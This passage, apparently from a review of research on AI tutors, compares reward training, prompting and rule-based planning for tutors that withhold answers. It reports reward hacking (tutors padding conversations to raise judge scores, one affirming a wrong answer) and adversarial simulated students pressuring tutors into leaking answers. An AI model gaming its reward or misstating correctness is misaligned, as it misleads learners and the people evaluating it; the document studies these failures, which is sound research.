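| Leaks | 6 of 8 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Leaks | 6 of 8 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Clean | 4 of 8 | −0.3 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Clean | 2 of 8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

The student model solves about 25% of these problems without any tutoring, so the last conversation probably achieved nothing. Training discourages that conversation as much as it discourages the leaks when λ = 0.5, but encourages it when λ = 1.5, because the leaks then lower the average reward so much. A large penalty can therefore reinforce withholding the answer nearly as much as helping the student.

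### What changing the penalty did

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor for each value of λ and tested them all on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family counted the leaks.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
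| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Same model, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Same model, preference pairs | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |

Reinforcement learning with no penalty taught the tutor to give the answer away, even though its system prompt forbade this. With the penalty weight λ set to 1.5, the tutor leaked the answer far less than the untrained model did, and the student gained almost twice as much. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations that the judge had accepted made both leakage and student gains worse.

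As λ rises, leakage first climbs from 10.6% to 18.4%, then falls to 15.1% and 5.4%. The tutor with λ = 1.25 does better than the one with λ = 1.0 on both measures. A test of 500 conversations would rarely produce the gap between 10.6% and 18.4% by chance, so the training runs themselves probably vary. The leaks that remain above λ = 1 cannot be due to too small a penalty. The training may have been too short, since each run covered only about a fifth of the problems, or the judge used in training may have missed leaks that the test judge caught. Either way, a developer who wants 10% leakage cannot work out the right λ in advance and has to train several tutors and measure their leakage.

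The penalty also applies only during training, so a teacher cannot adjust it in the middle of a lesson. Each row for TutorRL is a different model, which took about two days to train on four graphics processors and cost roughly $400, which is cheap. To vary the tutoring during a lesson, a developer could keep several of these models running and switch between them, or rely on the prompt.

### Effects on mathematical ability

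Supervised fine-tuning had made earlier tutors worse at maths, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a way to avoid this. The untrained model solved 86.8% of the GSM8K word problems and 75.4% of the harder MATH500 problems. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 79.5% and 66.0%. The TutorRL version solved 86.1% and 73.6%, and a version that writes out hidden reasoning before each reply solved 85.3% and 76.8%.

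These results should be read with caution. The fine-tuning run used a learning rate 40 times higher, so it changed the weights in larger steps, which may explain part of its drop in scores. The TutorRL scores also come from a stricter variant, in which any rejected conversation gets a reward of −1 regardless of the solve rate. That tutor raised the student's solve rate by only 12.6 points (20.5 with hidden reasoning). On the problem-solving part of MathTutorBench, the untrained model scored 87%, the λ = 1.25 tutor 83% and the λ = 0.75 tutor 79%, close to the fine-tuned model's 77%. Training on preference pairs barely lowered the model's scores on any of these tests.

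### TACT and English conversation

Direct correction is often the right move in language teaching, although TutorRL treats giving the solution as a fault. In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted teachers' replies from 260 real English lessons, held by text chat, into 13 strategies, including hints, flagging an error, direct correction and simple encouragement. In one lesson, a student described the chance of rolling a double six as "low". The teacher offered a sentence with a gap, "It is very ___ that you will get a double six", while the untrained model wrote out a complete sentence for the student to repeat.

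Training started with a little supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, followed by GRPO. For each point in a lesson the tutor writes eight possible replies. A judge model sees the real teacher's reply and its strategy label, which the tutor does not, and scores each candidate. The reward is

quality + 0.2 × grounding + 0.1 × format + 0.3 × strategy + 0.2 × acceptable − leak − off-task

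Quality is the average of five scores, rescaled from 0 to 1. The grounding and strategy terms reward wording that suits the intended kind of reply. The last three terms are either 1 or 0, so a leak or too much help lowers the reward by as much as a drop in quality from 1 to 0. Because the judge is given what the teacher did, it can accept a correction when one was needed.

On 78 test contexts, the overall score rose from 0.629 to 0.832, and the share of replies that leaked or helped too much fell from 35% to 3%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5. The reward and the test score came from the same judge model and largely the same rubric, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to that judge. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 0.663, but this is a poor test of the method because that stage used only about 150 examples and a very low learning rate.

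The ratings from learners are more independent. Fifty people each held four short conversations without knowing which tutor was which, and rated how well each tutor guided and supported them. The trained tutor averaged 5.54 out of 7, its untrained version 5.15, and two much larger models 5.47 and 5.45. That is a good result for a model small enough to run on a personal device, although the ratings measure learners' opinions of the tutoring, not how much they learned.

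TACT is also an example of training that uses strategies without giving the teacher control over them. All 13 strategies appear in the data and in the judge's instructions, but the tutor is never asked to use a particular one. It learns to choose for itself, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether a teacher could override its choice.

### How tutors exploit a reward

Developers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

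judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A reward score can reflect bias as well as quality, and the bias might favour long or flattering replies. Training raises the total score, so if bias is easier to increase than quality, the tutor drifts towards the replies that the bias favours.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores whole conversations on eight criteria, including accuracy, leakage, Socratic guidance and emotional support. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but conversations grew from about 7 rounds to nearly 17, probably because a longer conversation gives the tutor more chances to show each quality. A length penalty brought conversations back to 7 rounds without lowering the average score.

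Chang and colleagues also changed how the criteria combine. In the invented group above, a large leakage penalty outweighed the differences between helpful and unhelpful conversations. They calculate a separate advantage for each criterion and then average the advantages, so that none dominates. The tutor's score for controlling leaks, as measured by an outside judge, rose from 41 to 77 out of 100. Teachers who compared complete conversations preferred the trained tutor to its untrained version (66%), but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

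A penalty can also suppress behaviour it wasn't meant to target. In *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), a penalty for direct answers made a science tutor avoid scientific vocabulary in general, including the precise terms it needed for good hints.

Faults that no judge checks for can also survive training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation with their λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone pressed the square-root key instead of the squaring key and got 9, and the student has to find the intended result. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81² = 6561. The tutor leads the student to 81, states that 81 is the correct answer, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and congratulates the student. This conversation would score poorly on solve rate, but the judge's instructions cover only leakage and style, not whether the mathematics is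 right.

### Testing the student on a different problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trace much of the trouble to how TutorRL, which Macina and Sachan had also worked on, tests the student. The student retries the same problem with the tutor's words still in its context, so it can copy the answer. Their new method, EDUARDO, gives the student a new problem with the same structure and replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder. After a lesson on 3x + 5 = 17, for example, the test might be 4x + 7 = 27. The student can still see what it wrote during the lesson, so a note like "take away the number that was added, then divide" would help, but "OK, x = 4" would not.

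The reward is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

A rise from 25% to 40% gives 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2. If the tutor says anything false or gives away the solution, the conversation gets a fixed penalty instead. This resembles the stricter variant of TutorRL, but giving away the solution should no longer raise the gain, so the developer does not have to balance the gain against the risk of giving away solutions.

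The new test did not stop leaks without the penalty. A 4B model trained without the penalties gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method, and the student's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). The simulated student did about as well after copying the solution as after working it out, so training did not remove leaking. These figures come from one training run per version.

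The study also shows how much a leakage rate depends on the definition of leakage. It used a different judge from TutorRL's own test, and this judge also counted leaving the student only a trivial step. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 93% of conversations and TutorRL's tutor in 83%, while in TutorRL's own test the untrained model leaked in 29%. The two tests also used different problems and maximum conversation lengths, so leakage rates are comparable only within one study.

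### Learning to teach one simulated student

TutorRL and EDUARDO both use a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the student during training. The model makes real mistakes without being told to, but a tutor may learn what works on this model and not on a child. TutorRL also instructs its student to collaborate and let the teacher guide it, because it will face a test at the end. The tutor therefore gets little or no practice with a student who demands the answer or ignores the question.

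The score from a student model also distinguishes poorly between tutors. In the study by Macina and colleagues, capable tutors all produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29, and models that leaked answers in 83% to 93% of conversations still reached 0.13 or 0.14. Much of the gain seems to come from the student model having made an attempt before the test.

Chang and colleagues built a more varied simulated student, with an explicit record of what it knows and settings for traits such as perseverance and attention. Their tutor improved by 11 to 15 points whether they tested it with this student or with those from MathDial and SocraticLM. This is some evidence that the tutor can teach students other than the one it was trained with, although all three are language models.

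EDUARDO trains the tutor with a student that exists for only one problem, which causes a further difficulty. Its reward does not specify any tutor moves, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show which moves increase the reward in this setting. In the 27B version, requests for justification rose from 9% to 22% of moves, explanations fell from 19% to 4%, and requests for the student to work independently disappeared. The benefit of letting a student work alone comes on later problems, and this training has none. The method therefore removed fading, the gradual withdrawal of support that scaffolding requires.

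### Following instructions after reinforcement learning

Macina and colleagues also ran their 27B tutor on 100 TutorMoments situations, using both a plain and a detailed prompt. They used a different judge model from the original study, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

| Tutor | Support, plain → detailed | Challenge, plain → detailed | Restraint, plain → detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
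| EDUARDO-27B | 96% → 98% | 44% → 67% | 76% → 86% |
| Same model, untrained | 60% → 90% | 31% → 60% | 52% → 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% → 98% | 48% → 92% | 67% → 97% |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO did about as well as much larger models while generating far less hidden reasoning, which shortens the wait for a reply. Training led it to do by default much of what the untrained version did only when instructed to.

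The detailed prompt changed EDUARDO's mix of moves very little, partly because the mix was already close to the prompt's instructions. But EDUARDO still had room to improve at challenging students, where it ended well behind Claude. Training may have entrenched some habits that a prompt could otherwise have changed. Neither prompt included an instruction to explain directly, so it is unclear whether a teacher could still get a direct explanation from a tutor trained with reinforcement learning not to explain.

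## Testing how well prompts and training hold during a lesson

If a tutor has been trained not to explain, a developer has to test whether it will explain when a teacher asks it to. The four tests of control are whether a teacher can select a tutor move, set the amount of help, switch these settings during the lesson, and rely on them when the student pushes back. The table applies these tests to five ways of shaping a tutor.

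| Method | Select a move | Set the amount of help | Switch during the lesson | Hold under pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Partly. It can name moves, but the model decides when each one fits. | Partly. It sets a general level, in words the model has to interpret. | Only through rules written in advance, which the model has to apply itself. | Poorly in most small models, much better in at least one strong one. |
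| Prompt edited during the lesson | Probably, for moves that are easy to describe. Hit rates are missing. | Partly, for the same reason as a fixed prompt. | Yes, from the next reply, though the effect can fade. | About as well as a fixed prompt, plus whatever the teacher notices and corrects. |
| Imitation training | No, unless the examples carry labels for the moves. | No. The tutor learns the usual amount in its examples. | No, except through the prompt. | Poorly, in two tutors of this kind. |
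| Reward training | No. The reward scores a whole conversation and names no move. | Only before the lesson, by training another model. | No, except through the prompt. | Results conflict. One study found no gain over the untrained model, another found fewer failures than with prompts. |
| Instruction-following training | Yes in principle, through the prompt. | Partly. Examples are a poor way to teach "a small hint". | Yes in principle, but LearnLM's training instructions came at the start of conversations. | Unknown. The tests under pressure did not isolate its effect. |

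The evidence for these entries is very uneven. Several groups have measured whether tutors give away the answer under pressure, but there is hardly any data on how often a tutor makes the teaching move specified in its prompt.

### Why a setting weakens

The system prompt comes first in the context, and every later message adds more text. For each new token, the model's attention mechanism gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and combines information from them in those proportions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a study of models that play a role, cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suggested cause is that the system prompt receives a smaller share of the weight as the conversation grows.

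A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the prompt has 300 tokens, the conversation has n tokens, and the model weights each prompt token five times as heavily as any other. The prompt's share of the attention is then

share = (5 × 300) / (5 × 300 + n)

The share of attention on the instructions is 88% after a first exchange of 200 tokens and 23% after 5,000 tokens. Real models have many sets of attention weights, and training can keep some of them on the instructions, so the calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The explanation is still a hypothesis.

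The tutor's own replies are part of that growing text. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that open models' behaviour in one reply carries over into later ones, and that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 show largely the same pattern. The effect was strongest for refusals and disappeared when the conversation was not coherent. A lesson about one equation is usually coherent, so a tutor that has given an answer once is probably more likely to do it again, and one that has repeatedly declined may keep declining after the teacher has told it to explain.

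Training avoids some of this because the weights stay the same however long the lesson gets. But they contain only one policy, which turns a context into probabilities for the next reply. The teacher can pass a choice to that policy only by putting it in the context.

Reward training doesn't create such a channel either. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues score each conversation as a whole, without labelling any of the tutor's turns as a hint or a focusing question. If the tutor can interpret an instruction such as "give a hint", that ability comes from its earlier general training.

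### Selecting a move and setting the amount

The selection test takes little effort to run on a prompted tutor. A developer could take 50 student messages and ask the tutor to respond to each one with each of the seven moves, which gives 350 replies. To measure what the instruction adds, the developer would take the hit rate for each move and subtract how often the tutor makes that move unasked. With 50 replies per move, a hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is precise enough to find the moves that fail badly.

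Published studies come close to this test but do not run it. Fawzi and colleagues generate training material for their own method with prompts that name a move, but they do not report how often such a prompt works alone. KMP-Bench names a teaching principle and scores the quality of the reply, so a low score may mean that the tutor ignored the principle or followed it badly. In the TutorMoments test, the detailed prompt made most models ask for justifications far more often, so prompts do change the mix of moves.

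Current models probably do well on moves with a clear form, such as asking the student who wrote 3x = 22 how they got the 22. Moves that resemble each other are harder. In everyday English, "give a hint" covers both "What would undo adding 5?" and "So 17 − 5 is…?", although the second leaves the student only a subtraction to do. A teacher who wants the first kind of hint has to define it in the prompt, and perhaps include an example of each kind.

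The amount of help is even harder to control, because a word like "small" has no fixed meaning for the model. The model's trained tendency to answer also varies with what the student asks for. Lee and colleagues scored the replies of their uninstructed model from 0 (no substantive help) to 4 (a full solution). Replies averaged 3.72 for requests to write something and 3.38 for conceptual questions. The averages for two assignments on the same course also differed, at 2.91 and 3.58. If some of this variation remains under a tutoring prompt, the same setting will produce more help on some tasks than on others.

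More detailed instructions can make the amount clearer, up to a point. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and asked for a short essay. By 80 rules, no model ever satisfied all of them, whatever the list's format. Arithmetic explains much of this. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of following all N is 0.95 to the power N, or about 60% for ten rules and under 2% for 80. A reply that breaks one rule in 80 may still be good, but in a tutoring prompt the broken rule may be the one about giving answers.

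### Changing the instructions in a long lesson

The longest test of this kind, *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), uses everyday questions rather than tutoring. It consists of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a simulated person asks questions and sets rules for the replies. The rules come from real conversations and concern form and style, such as a word limit. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did better than the other ten models tested, all of them open.

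When the person gave one rule at the start and never changed it, the models' accuracy in following it fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. With three rules at the start it fell by 38%, and when the three rules came one at a time it fell by 63%. Part of the 63% drop comes from the test's design, because the model has one rule to follow at first and three at the end. But once all three rules were in force, accuracy was still lower than when the models had received them together. Gemini's accuracy fell by up to 12% with a single rule and 40% with accumulating rules.

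Replacing a rule worked much better than adding one. Each time the person replaced the old rule, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, so models switch rules when told to. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn.

The position of the new rule may be one reason. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) cites work showing that models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information near the beginning or end. The first rule stays near the beginning, while a replacement starts at the end, where it works well, and ends up in the middle as the conversation continues. A teacher who rewrites the system prompt keeps the new rule at the beginning, but the replies written under the old rule are still in the context. Canaverde and colleagues changed the rules only through the user's messages, so their results don't show whether rewriting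 the system prompt works better.

Tutoring instructions are probably harder to keep than these rules. A word limit applies equally to every reply, while "give less help after each success" requires the model to work out what the student has just done. A developer can measure how well an instruction holds by introducing it at turn 10 in place of an old one, then comparing the hit rate at turns 11 and 20 with the rate at the same turns in lessons that had the new instruction from the start. A gap at turn 11 would show how much the earlier replies interfere, and a larger gap at turn 20 would show that the new instruction is losing its effect.

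How well a model keeps following a rule can also depend on whether the rule forbids or requires something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds. In one case, a model obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Over the same turns, it always included an identification number as instructed. Some models did not show this decline, and Gemma 4 31B kept nearly all its rules in 363 trials.

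"Do not give the value of x" is also a ban, so its effect may fade in the same way. A developer could add a positive rule, such as ending every message with a question about the student's next step. The ban would still be needed, because the reply "x = 4. How would you check that?" follows the positive rule but gives away the answer.

Asking the tutor what its instructions are is a weak test of whether it follows them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* points out that a model can recall a rule correctly and still break it when it writes a reply.

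### Students who want the answer

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested tutors with simulated students who tried to get the answer. In the conversations discussed so far, nobody had tried to make the model break its rules. The tests used 240 GSM8K word problems, split evenly across four difficulty levels. The tutor's prompt included the answer, an instruction never to reveal it, and a warning that the student would keep trying to get it. A conversation ended as soon as the tutor or the student stated the answer.

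The simulated students varied in persistence, and the table compares the mildest with the most persistent. The last column averages over only the conversations in which the tutor leaked.

| Tutor | Mild student: student solved it first | Mild student: tutor leaked | Persistent student: tutor leaked | Persistent student: average turn of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the base of TutorRL | 61% | 14% | 82% | 6.30 |
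| TutorRL-7B | 66% | 17% | 83% | 8.65 |
| Fine-tuned on MathDial | 18% | 40% | 70% | 6.10 |
| SocraticLM | 37% | 34% | 70% | 2.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 10% | 34% | 10.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 4% | 70% | 10.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Not tested | Not tested | 80% | Not given |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 5% | 5.09 |

With the persistent student, reward training did not change how often the tutor eventually leaked, but it delayed the leak by more than two turns. The delay has some value, since a real student might do the next step, or lose interest, before the eighth turn. The benefit was probably small because TutorRL's training used a cooperative simulated student.

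The low leak rates with the mild student are partly misleading, because the test ended if the student solved the problem first. With Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 75% of conversations, and the tutor leaked in only 4%. Among the conversations where the student did not solve the problem first, the tutor leaked in about 16% with the mild student and 72% with the persistent student, who solved almost nothing. Its leak rate therefore still rises sharply after the adjustment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adjusted figures are 28% and 35%, so most of its apparent rise from 10% to 34% comes from the mild student solving the problem first. This adjustment is only approximate, because the problems that the student failed to solve were probably the harder ones.

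A developer who tested only with the mild student would badly overestimate how reliable these tutors are. However, the 83% figure does not predict classroom results, because the persistent student is a stress test and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often real students behave like it.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, and in 88% of those about programming tasks. In programming, where Zhao and colleagues counted a leak only if the tutor's code passed the task's official tests, even the mild student got a full solution 76% of the time. The tutor often began with guided reasoning, moved on to fragments of code, then joined them into a working program. Each step would have looked like scaffolding to someone reading one message at a time.

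GPT-5 leaked the answer much less often, in about 11 of the 240 conversations, but it sometimes gave away too much. In one conversation it told the student that the answer lay within a narrow range of whole numbers, such as between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as a leak because the prompt forbade only revealing the final answer. GPT-5 therefore did well on their definition of reliability, but it was less clear how well it controlled the amount of help it gave.

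Two defences in the same study sharply cut most of the smaller models' rates without retraining the tutor. All these results concern settings where the full answer is unwanted, such as homework and assessments, so they don't show whether a tutor gives the answer when the teacher has told it to.

### Failures other than giving the answer

A tutor can stop teaching without stating the answer. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a conversation as collapsed if the tutor leaks the solution, lectures, stops asking guiding questions, ignores a misconception or drops its role as a tutor. They tested tutors with a simulated student that kept asking for the answer for up to 16 turns, on 100 problems in each of five subjects.

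| Tutor | Collapsed, maths | Range over five subjects | Average turn of collapse, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that enforces Socratic questioning | 68% | 60–71% | 7.12 |
| Prompt with example dialogues | 47% | 43–52% | 5.68 |
| SocraticLM | 89% | 86–94% | 2.43 |
| TutorRL | 42% | 31–42% | 7.12 |
| Their own trained tutor | 32% | 24–32% | 9.38 |

Example dialogues in the prompt prevented about a third of the collapses in maths, though the remaining ones came earlier. Tutors trained to imitate good dialogues did worst, and SocraticLM usually failed within a few turns, as it did when Zhao and colleagues tested it. The dialogues used for this training may include few students who refuse to take part.

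Shao and colleagues trained their own tutor on pairs of good and collapsed replies, with an extra loss term that keeps the model's internal states for the two kinds apart. It had the lowest collapse rate in every subject. With 100 problems, a 10-point difference in any one subject could be chance, but differences in the same direction in all five subjects are more convincing. The tutor refused reasonable requests for help in only 2% to 3% of conversations, so it wasn't simply turning students away.

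TutorRL looks better in this test than in the earlier one by Zhao and colleagues, where it leaked as often as its base model. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different students and definitions of failure, and TutorRL's leak rate in the earlier test ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the student. Shao and colleagues also left out the base model, so their comparison cannot show how much the reward training contributed.

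Hazra and colleagues compared single questions with conversations of five to eight turns, using ten open models and GPT-5-mini. Their headline result is that "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% with single questions to 77.8% in conversations. This category covers students trusting the tutor too much, becoming dependent on it or getting emotionally attached to it, rather than answer leakage. Averaged over all categories, harm rose by between 6 and 11 percentage points, depending on the subject.

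Even that comparison doesn't cleanly measure decline during a lesson, because the short and long tests use different questions and the long ones are designed to escalate. It does show that a good result on single replies is weak evidence of how a tutor will behave over a whole conversation. In mathematics, GPT-5-mini's rate of cognitive harm, which includes doing the student's thinking, was 50% on single questions and 92% in conversations.

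### Rewriting the prompt at every turn

Fawzi and colleagues call prompting fragile, citing Zhao and colleagues. The best counterargument is that these studies test a prompt that is written once and never changed. A teacher can rewrite the prompt at any turn, and the tutor's next reply will take the new text into account. If the tutor has started to give too much away, the teacher can say so in the prompt, but can't change a training reward that was fixed months earlier.

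Good evidence supports this reply. In the *SEQUOR* conversations, replacing a rule restored first-turn accuracy each time. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departure from their instructions levelled off over time, and that simple reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. A program can add such a reminder before every reply with almost no extra computation.

Stronger models also follow instructions better, at least in some respects. GPT-5 leaked in 5% of conversations and Qwen2.5-72B in 80%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better still. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-72B leaked more than the 32B version, and on the single questions from Hazra and colleagues, its harm rate was lower than the 7B version's in only 17 of 33 comparisons. How a model is trained to follow instructions probably matters more than its size.

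Prompts therefore give teachers some control during a lesson, but that control is limited. A rewritten prompt changes what the tutor is likely to do next but doesn't guarantee it, and a correction made after the answer has appeared on the screen is too late for that problem. The teacher should also replace old instructions where possible rather than add to them, because the models in *SEQUOR* did worst when rules piled up.

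Rewriting the prompt also takes attention that teachers may not have. A teacher working with one student can read each reply and adjust the prompt. With thirty students working at once, the teacher would have to follow thirty conversations and notice, for instance, when a student fails at the same step for the third time, so a program would have to do most of that work.

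## Choosing moves and checking replies outside the model

A program can follow each lesson for the teacher, assessing every student message, choosing the tutor's next move and rewriting the prompt to ask for that move. The language model then only has to word the reply. Other software can check the reply before the student sees it. Neither design changes the model's weights, so a developer can adjust the rules without retraining.

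*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a very simple version. The student writes an equation for a maths problem, and ordinary JavaScript code checks it and picks one of three blocks of instructions for Gemini 3.5 Flash. While the equation is wrong, the code instructs the model to keep asking Socratic questions. After six replies without a correct equation, it instructs the model to state the equation and explain it.

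The prompt for 3x + 5 = 17 had a similar rule, but left the model to count the failed attempts. Code counts them exactly, and a student can't get the instructions changed early by arguing. The model may still not follow the block of instructions it receives. Code can check only answers with a predictable form, so it could not judge a student's explanation of why they added 5.

### How StratL chooses the next reply

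Puech and colleagues built StratL, their system for following a teaching plan, to handle free conversation. It goes through three steps after every student message:

1. Assess the student. A language model reads the conversation and selects which of 13 descriptions fit the latest message. They cover mistakes, requests for help, progress on the problem, and a strong lack of motivation or confidence.
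2. Choose the teaching intent, which is the goal of the next reply, such as giving a hint or asking for a guess. Ordinary code follows a graph whose arrows lead from one intent to another, each under a stated condition. If several arrows apply, the tutor gets several intents at once.
3. Rewrite the prompt. Every intent has its own sentence of instructions, and the code adds the relevant sentences to a fixed base prompt.

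In symbols, with H for the conversation so far and K for the problem and its solution:

state = assess(H, K)

next intent = graph(previous intent, state)

reply ~ P(reply | next intent, H, K)

Only the middle line is a program with fixed rules. Given the same assessment and previous intent, it always chooses the same next intent, which no prompt can guarantee. Language models still do the assessing and the wording, and they can make mistakes in either.

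Experts in productive failure helped design the graph. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor first tries to get them to find it. If the mistake persists, the tutor gives a strong hint. When the student asks for help, the tutor asks them for a guess, and when they show signs of low confidence, it gives a hint. If the student solves the problem in an unexpected way, the tutor asks about the limits of that solution, which encourages the student to look for another.

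### Two turns through the graph

Suppose the tutor has asked for the next step in solving 3x + 5 = 17.

| Student's message | Assessment | Next intent | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3x = 22" | Error in algebra | Get the student to find the error | "What did you do to each side to get 3x = 22?" |
| "I added 5 because it says + 5" | Error in algebra | Correct the mistake with a hint | "The left side has 5 added to it. What would undo that?" |

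The assessment is the same both times, but the intent changes because the tutor has already asked the student to find the error. If the student had replied "oh, 3x = 12", the graph would have led back to asking for the next step.

When a student writes "just tell me", this triggers the intent of asking for a guess, for instance whether x is more or less than 5. The designers chose this intent in advance, but the model that words the reply has the student's demand in its context and could still reveal the answer.

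None of the intents in this graph gives the solution, because in productive failure, the explanation comes in a later phase. A teacher who wants the tutor to show a step after three failures could add an intent with its own arrow and sentence, but would also have to edit the base prompt, which forbids giving the answer directly.

### The field study in Singapore

Puech and colleagues tested StratL with 17 ninth-grade students at a school in Singapore. They randomly assigned each student to StratL or to the same model, GPT-4o, with only the base prompt. Each student had 15 minutes to work on one assigned problem, either inventing measures of how consistently three footballers scored over five years or dividing 250 seats in a legislature fairly among six states.

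The researchers scored each conversation from 0 to 4 by how many key ideas the student found without the tutor revealing or directly hinting at them. For the football problem, they also counted the different solution methods each student produced, because earlier research links this number to how much students learn from productive failure.

Students working with StratL produced 2.6 methods on average, while students whose tutor had only the base prompt did not produce several. StratL also scored higher for key ideas on both problems. The differences on the football problem were borderline significant (p = 0.05 for methods and 0.046 for key ideas), with five students in one group and four in the other. The difference on the seats problem was not significant.

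On the football problem, students rated StratL's helpfulness at 1.2 out of 3, compared with 2.0 for the other tutor. Puech and colleagues found no significant harm to helpfulness, coherence or empathy, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a large difference. They point out that productive failure can feel unhelpful because it leaves students stuck for longer. The study is evidence that a graph can change how a tutor behaves with real students, but it did not test what they learned or include the explanation that should follow the struggle.

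### Does the plan need a graph?

A developer could instead describe the teaching method in words and let a language model choose the intent. Puech and colleagues compared this approach with StratL and two simpler tutors. A simulated student had three conversations with each tutor on each problem.

| How the tutor gets its intent | Solution methods, football | Key ideas, football | Key ideas, seats |
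|---|---|---|---|
| Graph (StratL) | 2.34 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| A language model chooses | 1.34 | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Always "ask for the next step" | 1.34 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| No intent, base prompt only | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The tutor that always asked for the next step got a perfect score for key ideas because it never hinted, so that score is weak evidence about the graph. The graph's main advantage is one extra solution method per conversation, measured over three conversations. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones might choose moves better from a description. Even so, a teacher can read a graph, see why the tutor asked for a guess, and change the arrow that led to it.

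### When the diagnosis is wrong

With a fixed graph, a wrong assessment also leads very reliably to a wrong reply. One student in Singapore complained that StratL kept asking them to check an answer that was already correct.

One of the researchers labelled a small set of simulated conversations to test the assessment step. About 82% of the descriptions the model selected were correct, and it found 75% of those it should have selected. F1, which combines these two measures, was 0.77. It fell to 0.70 when the model did not have to justify its choice first, and to 0.68 when Puech and colleagues gave the model only the most recent messages to speed it up.

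Such errors add up over a lesson, as missed instructions do in a long prompt. Developers can avoid some of them by using code for any check that code can do. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) makes this a design principle, so when running a student's program shows whether it works, that result overrides a language model's assessment.

### Plans for each problem

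StratL's graph contains a teaching method but no knowledge of particular problems. For older tutoring software, people had to write both. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024) cites an estimate of over 100 hours of expert work for one hour of tutoring. The paper's system, MWPTutor, uses a teaching method written by people and has GPT-4 work out the solution steps.

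For each step, MWPTutor starts with a pump. If the student remains stuck, it moves to a hint, then a prompt, and finally an assertion. For example, one step in solving 3x + 5 = 17 is 17 − 5 = 12. Code checks the messages GPT-4 writes for that step. A hint or prompt must not contain 12, and a hint must also avoid words such as "subtract". An assertion must contain 12. If a message fails, GPT-4 writes another.

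On 45 problems, a simulated student reached the answer every time with MWPTutor and 82% of the time with GPT-4 and a single tutoring prompt. Neither tutor gave the final answer before the student did. Part of the difference comes from MWPTutor's assertions, which give the student the result of one step so they can continue, while GPT-4 sometimes repeated itself without making progress. Human evaluators found that in 12 of 88 hints, MWPTutor asked for something the student had already said. A version that used only prewritten messages did so in almost a third of its hints.

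In *Planning-Guided Tutoring with Assessment-Driven Memory for Pedagogical LLM Tutors*, Li, Zhu and colleagues describe a newer system, ScaffoldLM, that generates a teaching plan from the solution steps. This reduces the manual work further, but someone still needs to check that the plan is sensible.

### Rules taken from teaching texts

In *PedRAG*, Nkambou, Nfor and Kengne used a language model to extract the teaching method as well. GPT-4o turned about 85 pages on Socratic teaching into 12 measures of the student's state, 31 teaching actions and 47 rules for choosing an action. After each message, the system updates the measures, picks a matching rule and puts the chosen action into the prompt.

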